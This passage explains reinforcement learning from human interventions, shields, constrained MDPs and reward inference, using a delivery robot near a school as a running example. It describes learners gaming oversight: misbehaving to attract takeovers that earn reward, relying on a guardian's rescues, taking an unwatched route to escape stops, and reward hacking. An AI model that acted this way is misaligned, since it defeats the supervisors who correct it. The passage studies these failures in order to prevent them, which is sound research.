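| Chance of a stop | Break-even λ | Standard deviation of one trip's return | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
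| 1 in 5 | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 in 50 | 600 | 84 | 196 |
| 1 in 500 | 6,000 | 268 | 1,996 |

A larger λ makes up for the rarity of interventions in the expected return, but it doesn't give the robot more interventions to learn from. If each short trip has a one in fifty chance of being stopped, the robot has a 36% chance of completing its first fifty short trips without a stop.

Engineers can limit the damage from a single surprise by capping the size of each update, as Iavorskaia and colleagues do in Res-HIL, or by using a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. *GAINS* (2026) uses such a loss, scaled to the reward, and a critic that estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. For the short route at λ = 600, the critic would learn a 98% chance of −20 and a 2% chance of −620, rather than a single average of −32. GAINS steers exploration toward actions whose bad outcomes are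 less severe. If the delivery robot compared only the worst 2% of trips on each route, it would choose the long one for any λ above 12, though only after experiencing some stops. GAINS is designed for inconsistent human interventions rather than large penalties. In simulation and on two real robot systems, it trained more efficiently than existing intervention-based methods, with less unsafe exploration.

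### RLIF and learning from interventions alone

RLIF avoids the choice of λ by leaving out the task reward. It gives a reward of −1 to the step before an intervention and 0 to every other step. Doubling the penalty would double every return and leave the best policy unchanged, so its size doesn't have to reflect anyone's priorities. For the delivery robot, the short route would have an expected return of −0.2 if the supervisor intervenes on one trip in five, and −0.02 if it is one in fifty. The long route would have a return of 0, which is better than the short route in either case but the same as the unwatched back route.

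The person may hold the controls for a few steps after intervening. RLIF stores those steps along with the robot's own but doesn't assume that the person acted well. It relies on the choice of when to intervene. In the researchers' model, the expert has one policy for acting and may use a different, better one for judging. The expert compares the learner's action with their own according to the judging policy's value function, Q_ref, and intervenes with probability β if

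Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ

When the loss in value is within the threshold δ that the expert will tolerate, the expert intervenes with probability 1 − β. The experiments used a β of about 0.95. This model would fit a person who can't insert a peg smoothly but can see that the robot is about to miss the hole.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one under the true, unseen reward:

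shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the expected return of the best policy, V_ref that of the judging policy and V_exp that of the expert's own actions. ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the two policies. DAgger is a standard method in which the learner imitates an expert's actions in the states the learner itself reaches, and its bound contains V* − V_exp but not V* − V_ref. Suppose the best policy earns 90, the judging policy 85 and the expert 40. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the last term is 5. RLIF then earns at most 10 points less than the best policy, while the bound for DAgger is 55. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that RLIF does better in every case.

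The guarantee holds only if β is above one half and the learner finds the best policy for the intervention reward. It also assumes that the expert applies the same test in every state, so it doesn't cover the supervisor at the school gate, who misses four bad trips out of five.

In simulation, RLIF's advantage over imitation was largest when the expert performed poorly. On a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, RLIF reached a score of 103 using interventions from an expert that scored about 20, against a reference score of 100. The best of four methods that imitate the same expert's interventions reached 20. When the expert scored about 110, the best imitation method slightly outscored RLIF, 113 to 109.

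However, even the weakest simulated expert decided when to intervene by using a value function learned from a strong policy's data. Its choices therefore gave the learner information about the task, and scores fell sharply when interventions were random or poorly judged. This makes the tests with real people important. In those tests, a robot arm started from five imperfect demonstrations. It learned to insert a peg within 20 minutes, succeeding in all 20 trials, and to unfold a cloth after seven rounds of practice, succeeding in 19 of 20.

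### Proxy value propagation

RLIF makes limited use of what the person does after taking over. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, assign a high value to the human's action and a low value to the one it replaced. They first considered doing this through the reward, with +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones. But training a critic requires the state that follows each action, and an overridden action is never carried out. The system could therefore give only the +1, which the learner could collect by misbehaving to keep the person in control. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful however much the person intervened.

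Proxy value propagation, or PVP, labels the critic's estimates directly. For every intervention, it minimises

(Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, learner's action) + 1)²

All other actions, and the human's, get an ordinary update with no reward, which moves the action's estimated value towards γ times the highest value available in the next state. At γ = 0.97, an action that leads to a state with a value of 1 ten steps later gets a value of about 0.74. These updates spread the labels to states where nobody intervened.

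PVP gives the overridden action a value of −1, so the learner no longer gains by misbehaving to attract a takeover. But it gives the human's action in the same state a value of +1, which also makes the steps leading to that state look valuable. PVP therefore teaches the learner to copy the person's action in a difficult state more than to avoid that state. The car with the safety driver could again learn to brake late. Peng and colleagues assume that people always demonstrate desirable actions, and report that poor demonstrations damage learning. If the supervisor only stops the delivery robot, and the system records standing still as the human's action, PVP would label standing still at the gate as good.

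PVP learns quickly when people correct it well. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, it reached an 86% success rate on unfamiliar roads after 40,000 steps, 14,600 of them under human control. An ordinary reinforcement learner reached 70% after a million steps and crashed about 1,740 times during training, compared with about 77 for PVP. In the CARLA simulator, the full method succeeded in 73% of tests, but a version without its limit on the size of the values succeeded in only 27%. Peng and colleagues attribute this difference partly to bounded values making training more stable.

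PVP had a lower success rate with the simulator's dense reward than without it, at 76% compared with 86% in MetaDrive and 47% compared with 73% in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the programmed reward may not match what people want. A difference in scale might also be responsible, because a good drive in MetaDrive earns a programmed return of about 350, while PVP pulls the value of every human action towards 1. Peng and colleagues give no spread across runs for the versions with added reward, which suggests one run each, so the results are only weak evidence that the dense reward did harm.

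In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) combined PVP with direct imitation of the corrections and trained two real robots, again without a task reward. Their method, PVP4Real, needed 2,000 steps per task, about seven minutes of supervision, and each experiment took less than 15 minutes. A wheeled delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor from camera images. In 20 trials of each skill, it succeeded 100% of the time at driving straight, 85% at avoiding fixed obstacles, 90% at avoiding a walking person and 100% at emergency stops. A policy that only imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded 25% to 60% of the time. A four-legged robot learned to follow a person and succeeded in every trial, including on sharp turns that had not occurred in training.

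On the real robots, Peng and colleagues compared their method only with imitation. The results show that a few minutes of intervention can be enough to teach a simple task without a programmed reward, but they don't show how much the low value on overridden actions contributed.

### Res-HIL's small, capped penalty

Iavorskaia and colleagues keep a task reward and add a penalty that is too small to compete with it. If t is the robot's last step before a takeover, Res-HIL changes the rewards of the I most recent steps to

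r_{t−i} − λρ^i, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces the penalty for earlier steps because they are less certain to have contributed to the problem. The team used I = 3 at seven steps per second, so the penalty covers roughly the last 0.4 seconds before the takeover.

Only the first K interventions in an episode carry a penalty. With the team's settings of λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and K = 2, this cap makes little practical difference, since it would take more than a hundred interventions to cancel the 10 points for success. It would matter more with a larger λ. At λ = 1, each intervention would subtract 1.96 points, so six would outweigh a success without the cap, which would limit the total penalty to 3.92 points. The drawback of the cap is that an attempt with ten interventions gets the same penalty as one with two.

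Iavorskaia and colleagues tested Res-HIL on five versions of real assembly tasks. The robot inserted a peg with small or large variations in its starting angle, fitted a vent lid edge first, and routed a cable around an obstacle into a socket using two or three cameras. They compared Res-HIL with HIL-SERL and three other approaches. The first was imitation from 20 or 100 demonstrations, without further practice. The second, ResFiT, learns adjustments to an imitation policy without human help. The third was Res-HIL without the penalty, the imitation loss or the rule that adjustments start at zero. The table gives final success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for the methods that practised.

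| Task | Imitation, 20 demos | Imitation, 100 demos | ResFiT | HIL-SERL | Plain version | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 84 | 4 | 100 | 24 | 100 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 60 | 0 | 94 | 12 | 96 |
| Vent lid | 44 | 80 | 0 | 84 | 12 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Res-HIL's clearest advantage was on the cable tasks, which require a longer sequence of movements and which HIL-SERL did not learn within 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL's successful peg and lid insertions were faster, averaging 2.0 to 2.7 seconds against 2.7 to 6.0 for Res-HIL. The table doesn't show how much the penalty helped, because the plain version lacks three components.

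The team removed the components separately only on the easy peg task. Removing the penalty slowed learning, and the operator had to keep intervening throughout. Without the zero start, the robot still reached 100%, but took 16 minutes instead of 8. The team did not report results for other values of λ or the penalty's effect on the harder tasks.

A penalty this small works well when the programmed reward matches the operator's idea of success, but it can't do much when the two differ. If the delivery robot's designer kept the penalty to a similar share, about 2% of the short route's 20 points, a stop would subtract at most 0.4 points, while the robot would lose 12 points by avoiding the school.

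## Vetoes as limits outside the reward

A large enough gain elsewhere in the reward will outweigh any penalty. Suppose the delivery robot's designer has set λ at 100, well above the break-even value of 60. The company then decides that speed matters twice as much and changes the reward from −1 to −2 per step. The long route's extra steps now lose 24 points, while the average penalty for a short trip is still 20. The robot goes back to driving past the school, although nobody at the company has decided that the school matters less.

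A penalty also comes only after the learner has done something wrong. If a person stops one short trip in five, the robot makes five on average to get its first penalty, and nobody stops the first four. Abel and colleagues call an action catastrophic if it is so harmful that the learner should never take it, even during training. A penalty alone can't prevent such an action, because the learner has to take it to find out that it is penalized.

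In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more generally that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, partly for reasons of accountability. Anyone can check whether the robot meets a limit such as "at most one stop per hundred trips", and relaxing that limit is a visible decision. Lowering λ from 100 to 50 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez et al. accept that a penalty is often the better choice for a preference. If people would tolerate a trip past the school to deliver urgent medicine, a strict limit would misrepresent what they want.

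Engineers can impose a limit outside the reward with a shield, which checks every action before it takes effect, or a constraint, which limits what the policy does on average.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set out the basic method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In one of their examples, a program controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and must learn to use as little energy as possible.

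The engineers start by writing a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. The 100-litre tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

They also need a model of the environment, but a rough one is enough. For example, one model specifies that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. It leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which the learner has to discover.

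A program then works out from which states the controller can keep to the rule forever. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst flows that the model permits. If W is the set of states from which the controller can still win, the shield allows these actions in state s:

allowed(s) = {a : every next state that the model permits after a is in W}

This makes the shield look ahead. Opening the valve when the tank holds 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and bring the tank to its limit. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

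The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has already been trained, because the learner needs no information about the shield. The designer has to decide whether a blocked choice earns a penalty or the reward of its replacement. In both cases, the shield must stay on after training, since the policy may still choose unsafe actions.

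For the delivery robot, the rule could be that it never enters a street beside the school, and the model could be a street map. At the last junction before the school, the shield would remove the turn towards it. If the street before that junction were one-way and led only to the school, the shield would block the robot one junction earlier. The robot would take the long route from its first trip, whatever the reward per step. The rule would also cover the unwatched rear gate, which an intervention penalty can't cover.

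### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded learner follows the rule at every step, both during and after training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation.

Both proofs depend on the model covering everything the environment can do. If the flow into the tank even once reached 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the shield's guarantee would no longer hold. The shield must also start in a safe state and receive correct sensor readings. The rule has to describe the real danger, since preventing overflow does not prevent scalding.

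Where these conditions hold, the method works well. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing how well the learner played. Computing the shields for the driving, grid and tank tasks took about two seconds or less, because the models included only what mattered for safety.

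### Where the rule and the model come from

Someone has to supply all this, and a person who presses a stop button hasn't written a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safe actions depend on the situation, something has to specify which ones are safe in each. *Position* makes a similar point about constraints, arguing that the difficulty of a problem isn't a reason to solve a different one.

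Software can do some of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or even read it. The tool then computes the shield once, before training. It can generate the model because the simulator's code already defines what each action can do, but no such code exists for a real street.

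The system can also learn from people which actions to block. Abel and colleagues propose recording every action that a person blocks. In a small environment, the record is a table, and the person can stop watching once the learner has tried each catastrophic action once. In a large one, they propose training a classifier on the recorded decisions, which takes over from the person once it passes a test on unseen examples.

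The paper lists three difficulties with the classifier. The person may have to watch for a very long time to supply enough examples. The classifier has to recognize some dangers early, since a fast car, for example, can't stop at the last second. It also has to catch every catastrophic action, even though the situations it meets keep changing as the learner changes.

They also show how much error a block can tolerate. Suppose a person's estimate of each action's long-run value is off by at most β. If the person blocks only actions that look more than 2β worse than the one that looks best, the truly best action always remains available, and every remaining action is within 4β of it. For example, if the estimates are accurate to within 5 points, the person blocks actions that look more than 10 points worse, and the learner's worst remaining choice is at most 20 points below the best. Blocking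 based on rough judgement can therefore be safe, but it only rules out large mistakes.

Corrections contain more information than vetoes about where a limit should lie. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct an action that the robot proposes. The resulting constraint is tight where people's corrections agree and looser where they vary, which gives the policy more freedom to pursue reward. The delivery robot's supervisor, however, only stops the robot, and only at the front gate. A classifier could learn from those stops to block the front gate, but they contain no information about the rear gate, so someone would have to explain that the objection is to the school.

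### Shields that learn their model

In many environments every action carries some risk, so a useful shield has to allow actions whose risk is small enough. To do this, it needs probabilities that engineers often don't know, even when people can state the rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reviews several ways to work without a known model of the environment, such as building an approximate one while the policy trains.

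Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities from samples. For each possible result of an action, they compute an interval that is very likely to contain the true probability, and they design the shield for the worst values within those intervals. They prove that a learner restricted by this shield meets the required safety level with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in their experiments.

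They compared these shields with ones built from a single best estimate of each probability. When samples were scarce, the best-estimate shields often missed the required safety level, while the interval shields met it. The interval shields earned less reward at first but caught up as the number of samples grew. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The team measured safety on only 15 test episodes per setting, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The team took these samples from a simulator.

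Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of which states can follow each action and estimate how likely each one is during training. Their system counts the observed outcomes, and every 1,000 episodes it recalculates the probability intervals and builds a new shield. The shield allows an action if, even under the worst assumptions, the learner could stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action meets that threshold, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest available.

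One of their five simulated tasks rewards the learner for visiting a series of checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The well may pull the learner closer at any step, and this becomes more likely as the learner gets nearer. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the learner can end the episode early by going to an exit. The table shows how the final policies performed, averaged over 100 training runs.

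| Method | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for crashing, no shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield built from the exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield that learned the probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In the first row, the penalty failed in the way supporters of hard limits predict. Brorholt and colleagues describe it as strong, but frequent checkpoint rewards outweighed it. A larger penalty might have worked, but someone would have had to find the right size. The learned shield was about as safe as the exact one, even though it started without any data.

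It was less safe during training, however, because one step in twenty was a random exploratory move that ignored the shield. A learner that has to discover which actions are dangerous can't also be guaranteed never to take them. Brorholt and colleagues exempted exploration on purpose, because when it had to obey the shield too, the learner stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the tasks it missed better ones.

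### What caution costs

With the learned shield, the learner earned less than half the reward it earned with the exact one. The learned shield blocks actions it has identified as risky, but also actions about which it has too little data. The learner tries those actions only in its occasional random moves, so the data that could unblock them builds up slowly.

Excess caution can even make the learner less safe. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes under the learned shield were unsafe, although the target was at most 5%. The learner had found a mediocre route early and flown it often, so the shield rated that route safer than routes the learner had rarely flown, and kept the learner on it.

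The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. In the gravity task, the reward was 24.61 and 47.1% of episodes were unsafe when the shield looked 6 steps ahead. At 200 steps, the reward was 1.24 and 1.5% of episodes were unsafe. In another task, the learner chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, both 100 steps long. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let it take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the shield looked 100 steps ahead.

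*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) responds to the charge of over-caution by proving that a perfect shield, called a safety filter in the paper, doesn't reduce the return that a learner can eventually reach while obeying the safety rule. Such a shield steps in only when an action could take the learner out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. It therefore removes only actions that no safe policy could use, so the best safe policy remains available.

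They tested the idea on a simulated car. Before each action, their shield simulated the action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. The car broke no safety rule in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its final return matched or exceeded that of cars trained without a shield. In the task of driving fast around a circle near a wall, the shielded car also learned faster, probably because it spent no time on crashes. When the team used a neural network to judge which states were safe, some violations occurred.

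This answers the objection for shields that block no more than they must, but not for a shield that relies on estimated probabilities. The gravity task gives a rough idea of the difference. Adding the exact shield reduced the reward by about 10 points, mostly because of the rule itself. Replacing it with the learned shield reduced the reward by a further 12 points or slightly less, because the probabilities were unknown.

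### Limiting the average number of interventions

A softer kind of limit needs neither a written rule nor a model. Researchers call an environment with states, actions and rewards a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit d on how much cost the policy may cause on average. If the cost is 1 when a person intervenes and 0 otherwise, the task is to

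maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected number of interventions per episode, discounted if the designer wishes.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) uses such a constraint to train a car under a guardian that takes over when the car drives dangerously or makes no progress. If nothing limits the takeovers, the car's policy can keep choosing dangerous actions, rely on the guardian to rescue it each time, and earn a high reward without being able to finish a trip alone.

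The designer no longer has to choose λ, because the algorithm can find it. The usual method looks for a policy and a number λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, that solve

max over π, min over λ, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

While λ is fixed, λd is a constant and has no influence on which policy is best. The learner is therefore maximising reward minus λ times the interventions, exactly as with an intervention penalty. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, ordinary algorithms can train on this combined reward while a second process adjusts λ. With a step size η, the adjustment is

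λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The designer sets the limit, and the algorithm looks for the value of λ that enforces it, raising λ when people intervene more often than the limit permits and lowering it when they intervene less often. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this multiplier as the price of violating the constraint.

### The delivery robot with a limit on stops

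Suppose the delivery robot can take only the short route or the long one, and the company permits d = 0.01 stops per trip. λ starts at 0 and the step size is 10. The robot always takes the route with the higher expected return at the current λ, and the company knows each route's exact stop rate.

When the robot takes the short route, its stop rate is 0.2, so each update adds 10 × (0.2 − 0.01) = 1.9 to λ. On the long route the stop rate is 0, so each update subtracts 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

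| After update | λ | Route the robot takes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | short |
| 31 | 58.9 | short |
| 32 | 60.8 | long |
| 41 | 59.9 | short |
| 42 | 61.8 | long |
| 61 | 59.9 | short |

λ passes the break-even value of 60 after 32 updates and then stays close to it. Nobody had to calculate that value, or know that the long route takes 12 steps more. If the company doubled the loss per step, λ would climb to about 120 by itself.

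From update 41 on, the robot takes the short route for one update in twenty. Its average stop rate is 0.2 / 20 = 0.01, which equals the limit. No fixed penalty would reliably produce this mixture, because one route scores higher unless λ is exactly 60.

Ramirez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 came that close. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, but every attempt takes a full training run. At the target, the multiplier method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest.

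Real learners don't switch routes instantly, so λ swings more widely. If the delivery robot needed ten more updates to switch, λ would reach 79.8 before falling, and at 0.1 per update it would take another 198 updates to return to 60. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces such swings to the update rule, which adds up past violations and so reacts late. The remedy is to let λ respond also to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, as many industrial controllers do. This damps the swings but gives the designer more settings to tune.

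### Limits that hold only on average

The most serious objection to these constraints is that they permit individual violations. The delivery robot meets its limit even if it drives past the school on one trip in twenty. Oh and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that a constrained process can still allow rare catastrophic failures.

The average can also hide what happens during training. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier guarantees for this family of algorithms let extra caution in one round cancel a violation in another. The robot's later updates on the long route could offset its first 32, all spent on the short one. They give the first algorithm of this type with a proven bound without this cancelling. Under their bound, violations become rarer as training goes on, but some still occur.

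If the company set d to zero, λ would rise by 2 per update, pass 60 after 31 updates and stay at 62, because no update would lower it. The robot would give up the short route permanently, though only after the same early trips past the school. But if people sometimes stopped it by mistake on the long route too, neither route would meet the limit and λ would keep growing indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing often means the constraint can't be satisfied.

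The limit also caps how often the supervisor stops the robot, not how often the robot drives past the school. If the supervisor catches one short trip in five, d = 0.01 allows the short route on 5% of trips. If the supervisor catches one in fifty, it allows 50%, and at one in a hundred the robot can take the short route every time. So an algorithm that finds λ by itself still depends on how attentive the supervisor is.

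A limit on average stops makes more sense when the company wants to limit the stops themselves. If its staff can handle one stop per hundred deliveries, it can set d = 0.01, and an occasional bad day does little harm. To keep the robot away from the school, the company would do better to write the rule down and enforce it with a shield.

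## Both signals as evidence about what people want

To write such a rule, the company has to know that people object to the school, and not just to one crowded stretch of pavement. It has only a supervisor's occasional stops and a reward of −1 per step, which an engineer chose without thinking about schools. Neither signal fully expresses what people want. A learner can instead treat both as evidence about a goal it can't observe, and weight each by how informative it is.

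Treating both signals as evidence removes the need to raise λ whenever the supervisor becomes less attentive. How informative a stop is depends on how much more likely it is when people object than when they don't. A supervisor who looks up a tenth as often will make a tenth as many justified stops and a tenth as many mistaken ones, so the ratio stays the same and each stop is as informative as before. The learner can also trust the programmed reward in situations its designer had in mind and doubt it elsewhere.

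### The programmed reward as an observation

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that engineers write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. The reward is therefore good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about others. If the true reward is r*, they model the probability that the designer writes the reward r̃ as

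P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment)

The designer checks the reward in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards for that environment. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and when β is large the designer almost always picks one that leads to the best behaviour. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one.

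Suppose each trip past either school gate is as bad as 20 extra steps if people object to robots near the school. The engineer could write the plain reward of −1 per step or one that also subtracts 20 for passing the school. If the training map has no school, both rewards lead to the same trips, and the robot can't learn from the engineer's choice whether people object. If the training map is the real neighbourhood, the plain reward leads to the short route and the other reward leads to the long one. If people object, the true return is −40 for the short route and −32 for the long one. With β = 0.1, an engineer who shares the objection writes the plain reward 31% of the time, and one who doesn't writes it 77% of the time. A robot that started with even odds and was given the plain reward would therefore put the chance of an objection at 29%.

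Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a grid towards a target. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and the target, but lava made up 5% of the test maps. A robot that optimised the reward as written often drove through the lava. A robot using the method inferred a range of possible true rewards and, at each step, assumed the worst of them. It reliably avoided lava when it could recognise the terrain types, and did nearly as well from raw sensor readings. It did less well when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a classifier that could recognise only the three safe types.

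The researchers point out that planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid a new and valuable thing, such as a pot of gold, as carefully as it avoids lava. They expect that the robot will have to ask the designer about such things. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a method that chooses informative pairs of reward functions and asks the designer to compare them. It performed substantially better in new environments than inference from a single written reward.

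### A stop as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same idea to almost anything a person does. The person chooses an option c from a set C, and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour ψ(c). If the person's goal is the reward r, the probability of the choice is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. In a correction, the options are all the ways the person could have pushed the robot. In a stop, there are two. Stopping the robot corresponds to the trip so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the rest of the planned trip. If D is the number of points by which standing still is better, the formula becomes

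P(stop | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD))

At β = 0, the person stops the robot half the time whatever it does, so a stop carries no information. At β = 0.1, a person who thinks standing still is 20 points better stops the robot 88% of the time. As β approaches infinity, a stop becomes proof that standing still is better. Jeon and colleagues call β the rationality coefficient and show that each value of β corresponds to a particular average amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best available ones.

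The robot combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β. How much a stop should count against the programmed reward is then partly an empirical question about how closely each signal follows the person's goal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends estimating β from data separately for each kind of feedback. Overestimating β seriously damaged what the robot learned. When people acted very poorly, their choices between two behaviours were more informative than their demonstrations, even at the same β.

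Jeon and colleagues combined three signals in a simulated case study, in which a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 possible reward functions. A written reward that worked in two training scenes ruled out many of them, but some of the rest led to bad movements in two new scenes. After one improved movement and one comparison, every remaining reward function gave the right movement in all four scenes. Jeon and colleagues treated the simulated human's choices as error-free, so the case study illustrates how the signals complement each other but not how they would perform with real people.

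### What one stop tells the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot gives even odds to "people object to robots near the school". If they do, the supervisor stops it on a watched trip with probability 0.2, and if they don't, with probability 0.01. After one stop, the robot's belief is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.95

If an objection subtracts 20 points, the short route's expected return is −20 minus 20 times this belief. The long route returns −32, so it is better once the belief exceeds 60%.

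| What the robot has observed | Belief that people object | Expected return, short route | Better of short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −30.0 | short |
| One stop | 95% | −39.0 | long |
| Ten watched trips without a stop | 11% | −22.1 | short |
| One stop and ten watched trips without one | 70% | −34.1 | long |

The ten trips count as evidence only because the supervisor was watching. Nobody could have stopped the robot at the rear gate, so a trip there without an intervention should not change its belief. A robot that counted those trips as approval would be wrong about the options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the effects of this kind of error. Some such errors do harm, while others make no difference on average.

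A robot that infers that people object to routes near the school will also avoid the back route, which a penalty can't make it do. If the robot is 95% sure of this objection, the back route has an expected return of −43. But the robot can only make this inference if "near the school" is one of the explanations it considers. If it can only attribute the first stop to the pavement by the front gate, it will take the back route next.

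If the robot considers both explanations, it can't use stops at the front gate to tell them apart, because both predict the same stops. Suppose it starts with 50% on no objection and 25% on each explanation. After a stop, each explanation has a probability of about 48%. The back route then has an expected return of −33.5, slightly worse than the long route. If the robot had started with 40% on the pavement and 10% on the school, the back route's expected return would be −27.8 and the robot would take it. Further stops would hardly change this.

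Asking the supervisor about the rear gate could settle the matter, because the answer would be a different kind of evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources narrows down the reward when each leaves open possibilities that the other excludes. It adds that within a single environment, most sources seem to leave similar possibilities open. Asking also matters after a mistaken stop, because a robot that has switched to the long route no longer passes the supervisor and so gets no evidence from further trips that could lead it to switch back.

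### Merging rewards that conflict

Multiplying probabilities works badly when the robot has a wrong model of one of the signals. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices becomes confident that she prefers cake. Every candidate reward is then very unlikely according to one of the two, so the products are all tiny, and the result may be meaningless after Bayes' rule rescales them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the robot should instead become less certain about what Alice wants.

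Multitask Inverse Reward Design works with behaviour rather than with the reward numbers. It simulates a batch of attempts, some maximising the first reward and the rest maximising the second, then infers a single reward that would explain the whole batch. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of rewards that produce behaviour between that of the two originals.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen where a robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo either step. One reward favoured toast and the other cake, so it made sense to make dough and wait for more information. Toast was worth 1 point under its reward, and the researchers varied the value of cake under the other from 0.01 to 0.7. When the robot added the two rewards, it always made toast, because toast was worth more. With the new method, it made toast much less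 often, although it sometimes did nothing. Similarly, a delivery robot could drive to the last junction its possible routes share and ask there.

Designers still have to judge how much doubt to keep. In another test, each reward gave 3 points for its top-scoring food and 1 for pasta, which uses flour directly. The method ruled out pasta because neither reward would have led to it, and then made dough. A more cautious variant didn't use the flour, in case both rewards had scored their top foods too high. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between being informative and being robust to errors.

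They also prove that following any reward in the inferred range does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards. This is a weak assurance for the delivery robot, because the worse original might be the one that sends it past the school.

### Repairing the written reward

A simpler approach keeps the programmed reward and learns a correction to add to it:

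repaired reward = programmed reward + learned correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction to the programmed reward from comparisons. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and pair its attempts with those of a reference policy, which needn't be good. A person chooses the better attempt in each pair. The training loss keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the programmed reward already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one. Both effects weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

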